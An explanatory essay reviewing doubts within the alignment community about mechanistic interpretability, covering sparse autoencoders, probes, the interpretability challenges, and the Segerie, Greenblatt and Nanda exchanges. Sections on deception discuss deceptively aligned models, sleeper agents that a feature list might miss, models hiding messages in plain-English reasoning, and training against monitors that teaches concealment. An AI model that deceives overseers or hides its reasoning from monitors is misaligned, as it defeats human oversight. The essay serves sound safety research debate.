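# Doubts within the AI alignment community about mechanistic interpretability

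## What do the skeptics doubt, and what are they arguing against?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network works by matching its internal components to algorithms that people can understand, then building up from these to an account of the whole network. This approach is one of the most popular kinds of technical research among people working to make advanced AI safe, but since 2023 some of them have argued publicly that it is unlikely to be worth the effort. Most of the critics share the aims of the researchers they criticize, and several have done interpretability research themselves.

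Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes a large language model's rules by hand. A training process adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well, which leaves engineers with a working system but no description of how it works. When the model reads a prompt, each of its artificial neurons computes a further number, its activation. Researchers can record every weight and activation, change any of them, and run the model again, but they mostly can't say what the numbers mean. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines the goal in its strongest form as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in something as explicit as pseudocode. The usual comparison is with recovering a program's source code from its compiled file.

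### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

The basic unit is the *feature*, a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the network represents internally. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the model's activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons. A *circuit* is a group of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit completes repeated phrases. Suppose a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again. One component has already tagged each word with the word before it. A second component, called an induction head, finds the word tagged "Harry", which is "Potter", and makes it more likely as the next word.

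Researchers began by looking for single neurons that stood for single concepts and quickly learned that networks don't work that way, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recounted in 2026. An invented network with only two neurons shows what can happen instead:

| The text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 1 | 0 |
| bread | 0 | 1 |
| law | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to both rain and law, which are unrelated, so only the two neurons together show which one a text is about. Storing more features than a network has neurons in this way is called *superposition*. It can create ambiguity, because a text about both rain and bread produces the pattern 1, 1, which is also the pattern for law. The scheme works well enough as long as rain and bread seldom come up in the same text.

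A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition by rewriting a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large set. In the invented example, it would have three outputs in place of the two neurons, and it would be trained to reproduce the original pair of numbers while switching on as few outputs as possible. Given 1, 1, it would switch on only "law", since one active output is fewer than two. That is usually right, but it is wrong if the text describes a wet picnic. An SAE for a real model can have millions of unnamed outputs, so a person or another AI has to guess what each one stands for from the texts that switch it on.

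A *linear probe* is a much simpler classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one concept they have chosen in advance. To detect law, a researcher collects some texts about law and some about other subjects, records the model's activations on them, and fits a weighted sum with a cut-off. In this example, the probe can add the two activations and check whether the total exceeds 1.5, because the total is 2 for law and 1 for rain or bread. The probe shows that information about law is present at that point in the network, but it doesn't show what the network does with it, so many people would not count a probe as reverse engineering.

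### Why alignment researchers took it up

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Developers check a model mainly by watching what it does, which covers only the situations somebody thought to test. Alignment researchers worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well under oversight because doing so serves a different goal. Such a model would pass any test it recognized as a test. The hope behind mechanistic interpretability was that a model's internals would be harder to fake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the goal of interpretability research to a highly precise MRI scan of a model, and wants the field to reach it before models become overwhelmingly powerful.

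*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, 2022) is the most-cited list of ways interpretability could be useful. A *theory of impact* is an account of how a line of research would reduce risk from AI. The list has 20, many of them overlapping. Nanda was then at Anthropic and went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

A large group of entries concerns auditing. Developers could inspect a finished model and release it only if they found nothing wrong, or check only for signs of deception, which Nanda thought a much lower bar. They could also inspect a model partway through training and stop a bad run before spending more on it. In other entries, interpretability might help researchers find regularities in how networks change with scale, predict sudden jumps in ability, or find a real example of a failure that so far exists only in theory. It might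 also improve training, either by letting people reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons or by making an interpretability tool part of the training objective. Regulators could demand audits if the tools for them existed, and rival developers who could inspect each other's systems would have more reason to trust each other. One entry, "microscope AI", is the idea of training a system and studying what it has learned without ever deploying it. Another is just the question of in what world understanding these systems would *not* help.

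Nanda had a small discussion group rate the entries. The group rated help for other alignment research highest and auditing for deception second, with regulation and cooperation between developers last. Nanda described the ratings as off-the-cuff, so they deserve little weight, but they brought out a real disagreement. Nanda preferred to keep interpretability for checking finished models, because a model that gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from the inside can't learn to disguise them, while training against a tool might break the tool. Others in the group wanted to use interpretability during training. They argued that a capable deceiver might evade inspection anyway, and that the tool could steer training away from deceptive models while they were still bad at deceiving.

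Nanda later commented that the list took one to three hours to write and that its main point was only that interpretability could help in many ways.

### Who the skeptics are

The first of the two long critiques of 2023 came from someone inside the field. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, began publishing *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) on 9 February. The original sequence has 12 posts, and he added to it in 2024. Daniel Filan (2023), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, introduced him as a researcher on interpretability and adversarial attacks, and as co-developer of a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses", hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a network. Casper also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, with Nanda and researchers from Anthropic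 and Google DeepMind. In the sequence, Casper complains that engineers can use very little of the large body of interpretability research. The posts are meant to review that work from an engineer's point of view and propose something better.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* six months later, on 17 August 2023. Segerie had taught interpretability, with enough material for ten hours of class, and later co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. The post grew out of a reply to Nanda's list. It draws on Casper's sequence, and Segerie thanks both Casper and Nanda for feedback. Segerie says the post is about interpretability for large GPT-style models, not small ones, but it also covers older techniques, such as heat maps of the pixels that influenced an image classifier's output.

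Segerie says at the start that he "erred on the side of making claims that were too strong" to give readers definite points to dispute. He adds that some of the ideas he attacks have no supporters, and that he included them only to explain a difficulty. Because he deliberately overstated his rebuttal, and the list of hopes he was rebutting was hastily assembled, the writers on each side probably disagree less than their texts suggest.

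Ryan Greenblatt's skeptical case is narrower and more careful. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that had run its own interpretability experiments. He set out his view in comments under Segerie's post and then in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (1 December 2023), a long written exchange with Neel Nanda and others. His doubts apply only to bottom-up research, which starts from neurons or circuits and builds toward an overall understanding.

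### Four different claims

Arguments about mechanistic interpretability tend to slide between four claims, and someone can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

**Full understanding is unreachable.** Segerie comes closest to claiming this. He sees no way for reverse engineering to succeed and objects that the field's central concept, the feature, still has no agreed definition. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* also suggests that the goal may be too ambitious, because much of a model's complexity goes into exceptional cases that no simple rule covers. Greenblatt makes the weaker claim that the field is very far from full understanding, and the exchange with Nanda opens with the admission that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail. Casper mostly objects to the field's methods, such as its reliance on toy problems, and these can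 be improved. Nanda has since moved somewhat closer to the skeptics. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's turn away from ambitious reverse engineering.

**Partial understanding is not useful.** This claim needs its own argument, because people get plenty of use out of things they only partly understand. Greenblatt defends it most clearly. He wrote under Segerie's post that mechanistic interpretability "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful", and he sets a demanding threshold for ambitious success. Nanda replied that explaining an important part of what a model does, or the gist of it, may be enough. Casper must be closer to Nanda on this point, because he asks for interpretability tools that help with particular engineering problems, and that would make little sense if only a complete account could help. Segerie argues instead that whatever one hopes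 to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it.

**Some skeptics argue that other work is a better use of people.** This could be true even if interpretability succeeded, since it depends on what else the same researchers might do. Segerie is the main proponent of this claim. His evidence is about newcomers. At the end of one training program in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were on interpretability. He is less sure about senior researchers. Richard Ngo's reply to Segerie's post begins "Strong disagree", but he conceded that on those numbers people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, so the two sides are closest to agreeing on this claim. Greenblatt called the field a reasonable bet for some resources.

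**The research does harm.** Among the main critics, only Segerie argued this at length, saying that insight into how networks work will help companies build more powerful ones, and that weak results will be mistaken for safety guarantees and falsely reassure people. The first harm can happen only if the research succeeds, while the second is a worry about research that fails. Both could be true at different times or of different results, but neither follows from the claim that full understanding is unreachable. In a later review of the post, Segerie judged the worry about more powerful AI probably wrong but stood by the one about false reassurance.

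None of these critics wants work in the field to stop. Segerie calls interpretability research "commendable" and wants some people to continue it. He is also drawn to two ideas that depend on a model's internals: finding a model's goal inside the network and redirecting it, and making models robust by disturbing their internal activations during training. Greenblatt thinks that top-down methods, which look for one high-level property without decoding the parts beneath it, have a clearer path to being useful and don't need anything like full understanding. The skeptical side of the exchange with Nanda criticized Segerie's post for extending its pessimism about reverse engineering to more modest uses of a model's internals.

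Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "interpretability" means. In a comment on Segerie's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended his company's interpretability work but also said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt. These positions are compatible because Shah uses the word for a much wider class of work than the bottom-up kind that Greenblatt doubts. If a linear probe detected a deployed model lying, Shah could count it as a success for interpretability, but it would not weaken Greenblatt's doubts about reverse engineering.

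## Why might a full account of a large model be out of reach?

Most published successes of mechanistic interpretability concern small networks or small parts of larger ones. Casper thinks researchers chose easy cases, which would make these successes weaker evidence that the same methods could explain a whole large model.

### Hypotheses that people write by hand

Casper's first complaint is cherry-picking. Some of the field's founding papers on image classifiers based their arguments on striking pictures, generated by computer to activate a particular neuron as strongly as possible. Casper, who often works with such pictures, says typical ones are much harder to interpret. AI Frontiers describes a similar problem with BERT, an early language model. In a 2021 study, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one of its neurons, but the pattern disappeared when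 they switched to a different set of texts.

Casper also objects that researchers tend to study tasks with simple solutions they already know, such as modular arithmetic, so they know roughly what to look for. Nobody will have that advantage when a powerful model fails in an unexpected way. He adds that if a person can easily write a program for a task, there is no reason to train a neural network on it.

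Casper makes his main argument in the fifth post of the sequence, *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023). Reverse engineering a network means guessing what algorithm it uses and then testing the guess. Casper thinks the testing may be manageable. One good method is *causal scrubbing*, in which researchers replace activations with ones recorded on other inputs, wherever the guess implies the swap shouldn't matter, and check whether the network still behaves the same way. The guessing is much harder. Casper compares it to program synthesis, the automatic writing of a program to fit a specification, and to translation between programming languages, both of which had scaled poorly to large problems. Researchers avoid this difficulty by having a person supply the guess, which is feasible only because the tasks are toys. Success on toy tasks is therefore little evidence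 of progress on the most important step, and Casper concluded that automating the guessing was the only kind of mechanistic work the safety community should prioritize.

A commenter objected that toy problems have often led to scientific theories that solved real ones. Casper agreed but replied that these toy problems are fundamentally easier than the real problem, and that about six years of work on circuits should have produced competitive engineering tools by then.

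The comparison with programming is partly out of date. In early 2023 Casper wrote that language models had had limited success at translating code, and they are now very good at it. But he also pointed out that translating Python into Java starts from readable code. A network's weights are not readable, so a model that writes excellent code still needs some way to get from the weights to a plausible guess about what they compute.

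### Casper's two puzzles

In February 2023, Casper set a challenge to address his own complaint about cherry-picking. He made up two secret rules for labeling data, trained a small network on each, and asked people to recover the rules and explain the networks. He and Nanda offered $1,500 in charitable donations as prizes. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles within about three months, spending roughly 24 working hours on each before the final tests and write-up.

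The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked at a late layer of 200 neurons and found 48 that responded to images resembling one particular handwritten "1". Another 31 responded to images resembling its negative, with light and dark reversed, and the remaining 121 did nothing useful. If either group responded strongly, the network output 1, and otherwise it output 0. This matched Casper's rule, which gave the label 1 to images very close to the chosen "1" or very far from it. Under causal scrubbing, 93 to 94% of the network's outputs stayed the same.

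The second network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind large language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule was a contrived formula involving squares, square roots and a remainder after division by eight. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no trace of the formula in the network. It had in effect memorized a picture of which pairs go with which answer and filled in the gaps between the pairs it had seen. Each number added a stored amount to two running totals, and the network answered 1 only if both totals were high enough. A simplified version of this account, with four lists of 114 numbers and two cut-offs, matched the network's answer on 91.5% of pairs.

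Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), called the first solution a clear win and accepted the second "with an asterisk", since nobody had recovered the rule. He drew the pessimistic lesson that if networks mostly interpolate between remembered examples, they may not contain the neat programs many people hope to find. That would also make microscope AI less promising, because a researcher could understand a network thoroughly and learn nothing new about the subject it was trained on. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see the result as a failure, since they had wanted to know what the network was doing and had mostly found out.

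They seem to be right about that, at least where safety is concerned. An auditor needs to know how the model in front of them works, whether or not it works elegantly. The puzzles also count somewhat against Casper's complaint about cherry-picking, because he chose the networks himself and both were explained sooner than he expected. This evidence is imperfect, since Casper had published the chosen "1" as a hint and someone else used it to find the first rule without looking inside the network, though Casper was confident that the winners didn't need the hint.

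The public puzzles have stayed small, so they could not show that the approach scales. In Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), contestants had to reverse-engineer a transformer with 9,600 parameters (adjustable numbers) that counts the different symbols in a list of ten. AI Frontiers describes DeepMind's 2023 attempt to find the components that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. The work took months, and the components the researchers identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

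### How much does an explanation have to explain?

Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on which tasks researchers choose. He and Buck Shlegeris, a colleague at Redwood Research, made it in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the December 2023 exchange with Nanda that Oliver Habryka moderated. It concerns *performance explained*, the share of a model's advantage over a crude baseline that survives when researchers replace a component, or the whole model, with their explanation of it. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

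performance explained = (baseline loss − loss using the explanation) ÷ (baseline loss − loss of the real model)

For a single component, the baseline is usually the model's loss when the component's output is fixed at its average. For a whole model, it could be the loss of a program that predicts text using only word frequencies. In an invented example, this program has a loss of 7.0, a weaker language model 2.1 and a stronger one 2.0.

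| What stands in for the stronger model | Loss | Performance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 7.0 | 0% |
| The weaker model | 2.1 | 4.9 ÷ 5.0 = 98% |
| An explanation that closes half the remaining gap | 2.05 | 4.95 ÷ 5.0 = 99% |
| The stronger model itself | 2.0 | 100% |

An explanation of a large model could score highly and still miss everything that makes the model more capable than a weaker one, and those new abilities are what worry safety researchers. Shlegeris raised the point first, observing that GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, is already most of the way to GPT-4 on the measure used to score explanations. Greenblatt then roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% would perform only as well as GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the figure. He proposed a bar of about 99% for large models.

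The results available in 2023 fell far short of that standard. Shlegeris guessed that code that only completed repeated phrases would recover 10 to 20% of what an induction head contributes, and Greenblatt said this fitted Redwood's experiments. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 Small that performs "copy suppression", which makes the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. Researchers he had supervised could explain 77% of its effect, or 30 to 40% with a more specific account of how it works. Even for the image puzzle, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation fell short, preserving about 94% of the network's answers. Guessing would have preserved about half, so the explanation scores around 88% on a similar scale.

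Later benchmarks have mostly made a different kind of measurement more rigorous. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses four tasks and five models to test how precisely and concisely a method can locate the pathways or variables behind a behavior. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built on that benchmark and still calls progress in the field hard to measure. Scores for locating a circuit can't be compared with the 77% for copy suppression. Nanda and Shlegeris agreed in their exchange that a set of important components is not yet an explanation, because someone still has to say what each component does.

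Nanda found the argument about GPT-3.5 "compelling" but did not accept the 99% bar. He replied, among other things, that the gap between two models may lie in a few crucial places. In the invented example, the stronger model's average advantage of 0.1 could come from being 0.1 better on every word, or from being 5.0 better on one word in fifty and no better elsewhere. In the second case, researchers could measure how much of the stronger model's performance an explanation accounts for on just those words. The weaker model would score very badly there, so even an explanation that scored 50% would capture something the weaker model lacks.

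This seems to be the best reply to Greenblatt, and he partly accepted it. He wrote in a comment that if GPT-3.5 did half as well as GPT-4 on some task, explaining 80% of GPT-4's performance on it would be interesting. But he expected this to be much harder than scoring 80% on ordinary web text, since success at a difficult task depends on many parts of a model working together. Shlegeris suggested testing this directly by adding an explanation derived from a large model to a small one, then checking whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large one's performance on a task it normally fails. He and Greenblatt expected the attempt to fail, and Nanda was "not super optimistic".

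Nanda also argued that the measurement itself causes some of the lost performance. Overwriting one component gives the rest of the model activations unlike any in its training, so the model may do badly even if the explanation is right. Shlegeris asked how anyone could tell this apart from a wrong explanation. A small example from the image puzzle supports Nanda. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tried to switch off the neurons that detected the negative image by setting them to zero. But these neurons normally rest below zero, so the change pushed almost every image into class 1. When they used each neuron's lowest value instead, the results matched their predictions. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around an explanation before scoring it, which would remove some of these errors. But the retrained parts might learn to do whatever the explanation had left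 out.

Even some defenders of the field doubt that better measurement will produce a full account. Rohin Shah commented that to explain 99% of even a piece of a model's behavior, researchers have to include so much of the model that the explanation no longer simplifies anything. He guessed that this is because the networks really are messy, while another commenter, John Wentworth, blamed primitive methods. Shah remained optimistic because he wasn't convinced that useful work needs 99%.

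### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

Nanda's more basic reason for hope was that models clearly have more structure than chance would produce, since otherwise researchers would never have found things like induction heads. Greenblatt strongly agreed about the structure but wanted a much higher standard. Researchers can check Nanda's claim by applying the same tools to a network with random weights, which has no learned algorithms to find.

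Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, explained why a tool might fail this check. He imagined a network that draws animals using fifty general quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on its activations might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" because the pictures fall into those groups, even though the network uses neither concept to draw them. These features would reflect real patterns in the data but would not show how the network works. The blogger nostalgebraist replied that sparse autoencoders suit language models better than this imaginary network, because a language model can do a huge number of things but does roughly one at a time.

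Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, and two collaborators had already run the experiment. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model, and on a copy with randomized weights. The randomized copy's features looked bad. The most interesting ones each responded to a single word, and most of the others switched on for over a tenth of all words with no obvious pattern.

The results were less comforting for larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a standard automatic score, in which one language model describes a feature from examples and then a model uses the description to judge which highlighted words activate the feature. As in Marks's test, the smallest models showed a clear gap between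 trained and random weights. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the scores overlapped.

The features still differed. In trained models they responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers handled more abstract ideas, while in randomized models they stayed tied to one or a few words. The result is therefore consistent with Nanda's claim that trained networks have real structure, but a high score on the usual metric is poor evidence that an SAE has found it. The result also complicates Casper's hope of automating hypotheses. Language models can now describe features by the thousand, but their descriptions score about as well for randomized models, which have learned nothing.

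Other tools have the same weakness. AI Frontiers cites a 2020 study of saliency maps, the heat maps used to explain image classifiers. The maps barely changed when researchers randomized some of a classifier's layers. In his fifth post, Casper draws a similar warning from work by Ramanujan and colleagues, who got networks with random weights to perform tasks just by deleting the connections that hurt performance. A researcher who trims a model until only a "circuit" for some task remains could therefore have created the circuit by trimming.

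MRI scans, to which Amodei compares interpretability, can produce false findings. Neuroscientists once scanned a dead salmon while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analyses of the time showed apparent responses in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar false findings from random networks, including some from probes and from experiments that intervene on a network's activations. It argues that researchers should treat each explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. This would make the field's findings more trustworthy but would probably reduce their number.

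### Arguments from complexity

Another objection is that large networks are too complex to explain, however good the tools become. The most formal version comes from theoretical computer science. Networks can imitate logic circuits, and deciding whether *any* input makes a given circuit output "yes" is an NP-complete problem, a kind for which researchers do not expect to find a fast method that always works. A practical tool therefore probably cannot answer every such question about every network.

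But this result is about the hardest networks anyone could construct, and networks trained on real data are a very special subset. Engineers routinely check industrial chip designs with huge numbers of variables, although the general problem is just as hard in theory. Trained networks might be similarly manageable, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they are.

Another version of the argument appeals to *computational irreducibility*, the idea that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them. Ecosystems may be like this, and perhaps large networks are too. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because irreducibility is a matter of degree and chemists predict a great deal without following every particle. Researchers can also copy a network, read every number in it and rerun it exactly, which they can't do with an ecosystem.

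The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned a version of this question into a contest. Contestants get networks with random weights and must estimate each neuron's average value over random inputs. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* describes the aim as predicting a network's behavior from its structure instead of running it many times, and the scoring rewards accurate answers that use little computation. Good results would show that these averages can be estimated with less computation than repeated runs, even in networks with no learned structure, but people might still be unable to understand the methods, and the methods might miss rare behavior in a trained model.

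Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the least technical version of the argument in their AI Frontiers essay. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could have built something far smaller. Any short explanation will therefore tend to leave out the exceptional cases, where the risks often arise. They would rather study models the way meteorologists study weather, starting from large-scale patterns instead of molecules.

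This is a convincing argument against a short explanation, but an explanation can be long. No single engineer can hold a large operating system in mind, yet teams maintain one by understanding it a piece at a time. That works because programmers deliberately divide software into parts with limited effects on each other, and nobody has designed a neural network that way. How far training produces such divisions on its own is an empirical question. Nanda's expectations were already modest in 2023, when he thought models were probably "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, which would make a score of 99% very surprising. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he saw the field as one useful tool among many.

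## Would understanding a model's internals make it safer?

Segerie argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that even if researchers learned to explain a good part of a large model, this would do little to reduce the risk. He examines the hoped-for uses one at a time, and his critics have answered some of his arguments much better than others.

### Checking every feature

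The most ambitious plan is *enumerative safety*, which means listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Segerie thinks it is "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature isn't dangerous or harmless in itself. A model with a feature that responds to guns might be inclined to violence, or it might just be able to recognize a gun, as a safe model should.

The abilities that worry people also have harmless parts. Situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, probably draws on features for the date, the place and the user's needs, and removing those would make the product worse. Some of the danger may also lie outside the network. Segerie borrows an example from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, of a system that looks things up in a recipe book and follows the recipes. Even someone who understood the system perfectly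 would need to read the book to know what it would do.

Segerie's other main objection is that nobody has properly defined "feature". A commenter replied that "gene" and "species" are fuzzy concepts too, and that biologists learned a great deal by using them, including how fuzzy they are. That is a good answer to the complaint about definitions, but it doesn't address the gun example, because a biologist could have a complete list of an animal's genes and still not know whether the animal bites.

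Another commenter compared features to biochemistry, which doesn't explain how brains think but which neuroscientists still need. The commenter also mentioned transistors, and Segerie replied only to that point, saying that people study transistors to make computers faster but make software safer through testing, standards and legal liability.

In 2023 Segerie also thought superposition made the list impossible to compile, because researchers would have to check every combination of neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have made that claim look too strong. In a review of his own post, written around the turn of 2025, he said he was "genuinely surprised" by how well they worked. But he also raised a new problem, using the example of a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves well until it meets some trigger. If researchers train an SAE only on activations from the model's good behavior, nothing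 in that data would lead the SAE to learn a feature for the bad behavior, so the list would show no sign of it. He admits the example may be a little unfair, because a real sleeper agent's training data does include the bad behavior.

Dmitry Vaintrob defends a less ambitious plan in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. He agrees that a neuron-by-neuron account of a model is neither likely nor desirable. But engineers can predict whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations of its crystals, because those vibrations affect the bridge as a whole only through a few quantities, such as heat and strain. If neural networks work the same way, perhaps only a handful of high-level behaviors are active for each word a model writes. Deception would be one of them, so checking for it might take little effort.

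Vaintrob doesn't think this story is more likely than not. He offers it to show that nobody can dismiss the whole field with a general argument, and it succeeds. It is less useful as a defense of enumerative safety, because it doesn't involve listing everything. Abram Demski read Segerie's post to see whether it would dissuade him from doing interpretability work. He agreed about enumerative safety but was mostly unmoved, because the work he had in mind was closer to finding a model's goal and redirecting it, an idea he thought Segerie had barely criticized.

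### Catching a deceptive model

Segerie is most confident about deception, which he calls the main motivation for the field. His best argument comes from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who favors interpretability. A deceptively aligned model might not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. Just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for seizing it. It may simply have concluded that pleasing whoever is in charge is a good general strategy. An inspector would then find no plan to seize power, because the model would not have formed one yet.

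Segerie also doubts that interpretability would be the first method to detect deception. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a GPT-style model deceiving people, he would expect the researchers to have found the deception mostly with ordinary prompts. Hubinger had sorted interpretability into eight levels of difficulty, and only the two highest would help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two.

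In a footnote, Segerie quotes two further doubts about what an audit achieves. Rohin Shah argued that an audit changes nothing if the model is fine, and that if the model is deadly, the careful developer holds it back but someone else releases a similar one. Charlie Steiner added that a developer can't just try again after a bad result, because the next model will probably have the same fault unless somebody understands what went wrong. Both doubts apply just as much to audits that only look at behavior, so they don't favor Segerie's alternatives. Steiner's seems to slightly favor interpretability, which might help developers understand the fault.

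Hubinger replied in the comments that Segerie had quoted only half of his view. He thought detecting deception with interpretability was very hard, but that the other methods were harder still. Segerie hoped to catch deception by reading a model's written reasoning. Hubinger objected that the model needn't write its deception down legibly, and that training it not to write deceptive reasoning might only make it better at hiding the deception. He thought interpretability might let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they want.

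The first part of this reply works, because Segerie has to show that the alternatives are better, not only that interpretability is hard. The second part has the same problem it criticizes. It is open to Nanda's worry about training against a tool, which Segerie also raised by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

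In 2025, Nanda wrote that he no longer believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for very powerful systems. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, have deep flaws, but he thought people had been holding them to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things, and it seems extremely hard to prove that a model contains no deception, because nobody knows whether that requires understanding 90% of it or 99.99%.

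But Nanda still wants to use interpretability, as one layer of defense among several. A mediocre check is worth having if it fails in different cases from the other checks. In an invented example, behavioral tests miss 10% of deceptive models and a linear probe misses 50%:

| How the misses overlap | Deceptive models that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| The misses are unrelated | 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% |
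| The probe misses every model that passes the behavioral tests | 10% |

In the first case, a probe that is much worse than the behavioral tests still halves the number of deceptive models that get through. In the second, it adds nothing. The probe's value therefore depends heavily on how much its failures overlap with those of the tests, which a head-to-head comparison doesn't measure.

Developers can combine interpretability with other methods, which is the best answer to Segerie's general claim that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He compares methods as if a developer had to pick one. Nanda suggests using a model's internals to improve behavioral tests, for instance by changing its activations so that it doesn't think it is being tested, and to come up with explanations when it does something strange. Still, interpretability would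 probably not be Nanda's first choice for early powerful systems. He thought reading the model's written reasoning was an easier place to start, which is roughly Segerie's view.

### Readable reasoning

Segerie's case for written reasoning depends on his guess that a roughly human-level model couldn't plan a takeover in a single forward pass, which is one run of the calculation that produces the next word. If he is right, the model would have to write out intermediate steps, which people or other models could read. Fabien Roger, who had set out this hypothesis in detail, gave it a 20% chance of being right. Segerie gave it 60% and wanted developers to help make it true by training models to work step by step in ordinary English.

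He mentioned a more radical version called *cognitive emulation*, in which several weaker models do the work of a stronger one by sending each other messages in plain English. He expected this to be extremely hard to engineer and to reduce performance too much for anyone to use it.

One commenter objected that plain English can carry a hidden message, for example in the first letter of every fourth word. Segerie had accepted that models might do this but thought suitable training would make it unlikely. In his later self-review, he thought his guess about written reasoning had probably been right, but he worried about new designs that let a model reason in activations instead of words. If developers adopted those designs, his preferred method would stop working and they would have to look at the internals. That seems like a good reason for some people to work on interpretability even if he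 is right about today's models.

### Predicting future systems

One hope on Nanda's list was that interpretability would help people predict what later models can do. One of his examples was that models develop induction heads suddenly, which shows that abilities can appear quickly during training. Segerie replies that researchers didn't need interpretability to see this, because they tracked the model's loss and checked when it became able to repeat random sequences. By looking inside the model, they learned which components had appeared at the same time.

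Segerie says the same about *grokking*, in which a network that has only memorized its training examples abruptly starts getting new ones right. People noticed it first and explained it afterwards. The image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't spell, but two months later Imagen could, and nobody looked inside either model. He advises anyone who wants to know what is coming to read the latest conference papers.

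Segerie asked for an example of interpretability finding something before anyone had seen it in a model's behavior. A commenter answered that nobody expects *current* tools to predict the future, but that if people could reverse-engineer GPT-4, they could say how much further such models might improve. This matches what Nanda hoped for, but it is a hypothetical future success, not the example Segerie requested, and it assumes the full success that Greenblatt and others doubt.

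### Does research need a theory of impact?

Richard Ngo thought Segerie was asking the wrong kind of question. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thinks alignment researchers spend too much time reasoning backward from the outcome they want, and too little looking for places where they can learn quickly from experiments. He considers interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and thinks that is enough to recommend it.

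Segerie replied that this "proves too much", since one could defend almost any research the same way. Ngo answered that people can recognize good basic science in advance by its deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality. He also objected to how often Segerie had written that he didn't see how something could work, arguing that nobody sees how until someone invents the technique.

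Another commenter gave the example of someone who wants to mass-produce superconductors. That person might try to understand how they work, but might do better by testing many materials and looking for patterns. "Understanding" can mean many things, and the commenter thought that saying basic research is valuable doesn't settle which kind researchers should pursue.

A commenter called interstice asked why people who want a principled understanding of deep learning don't work directly on theory, such as the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical treatment of very wide networks in which individual neurons don't learn new features during training. Ngo doubted that such theories would connect to the real world. The discussion turned to a small network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. It had built an internal representation of the board, which the theory can't account for.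 Segerie had called this result really useful for outreach, but added in passing that the network's skill at Othello should be enough to make the point. But theorists couldn't have learned from that skill alone what their theory was missing. Interstice thought finding where a theory breaks down was the right use of interpretability.

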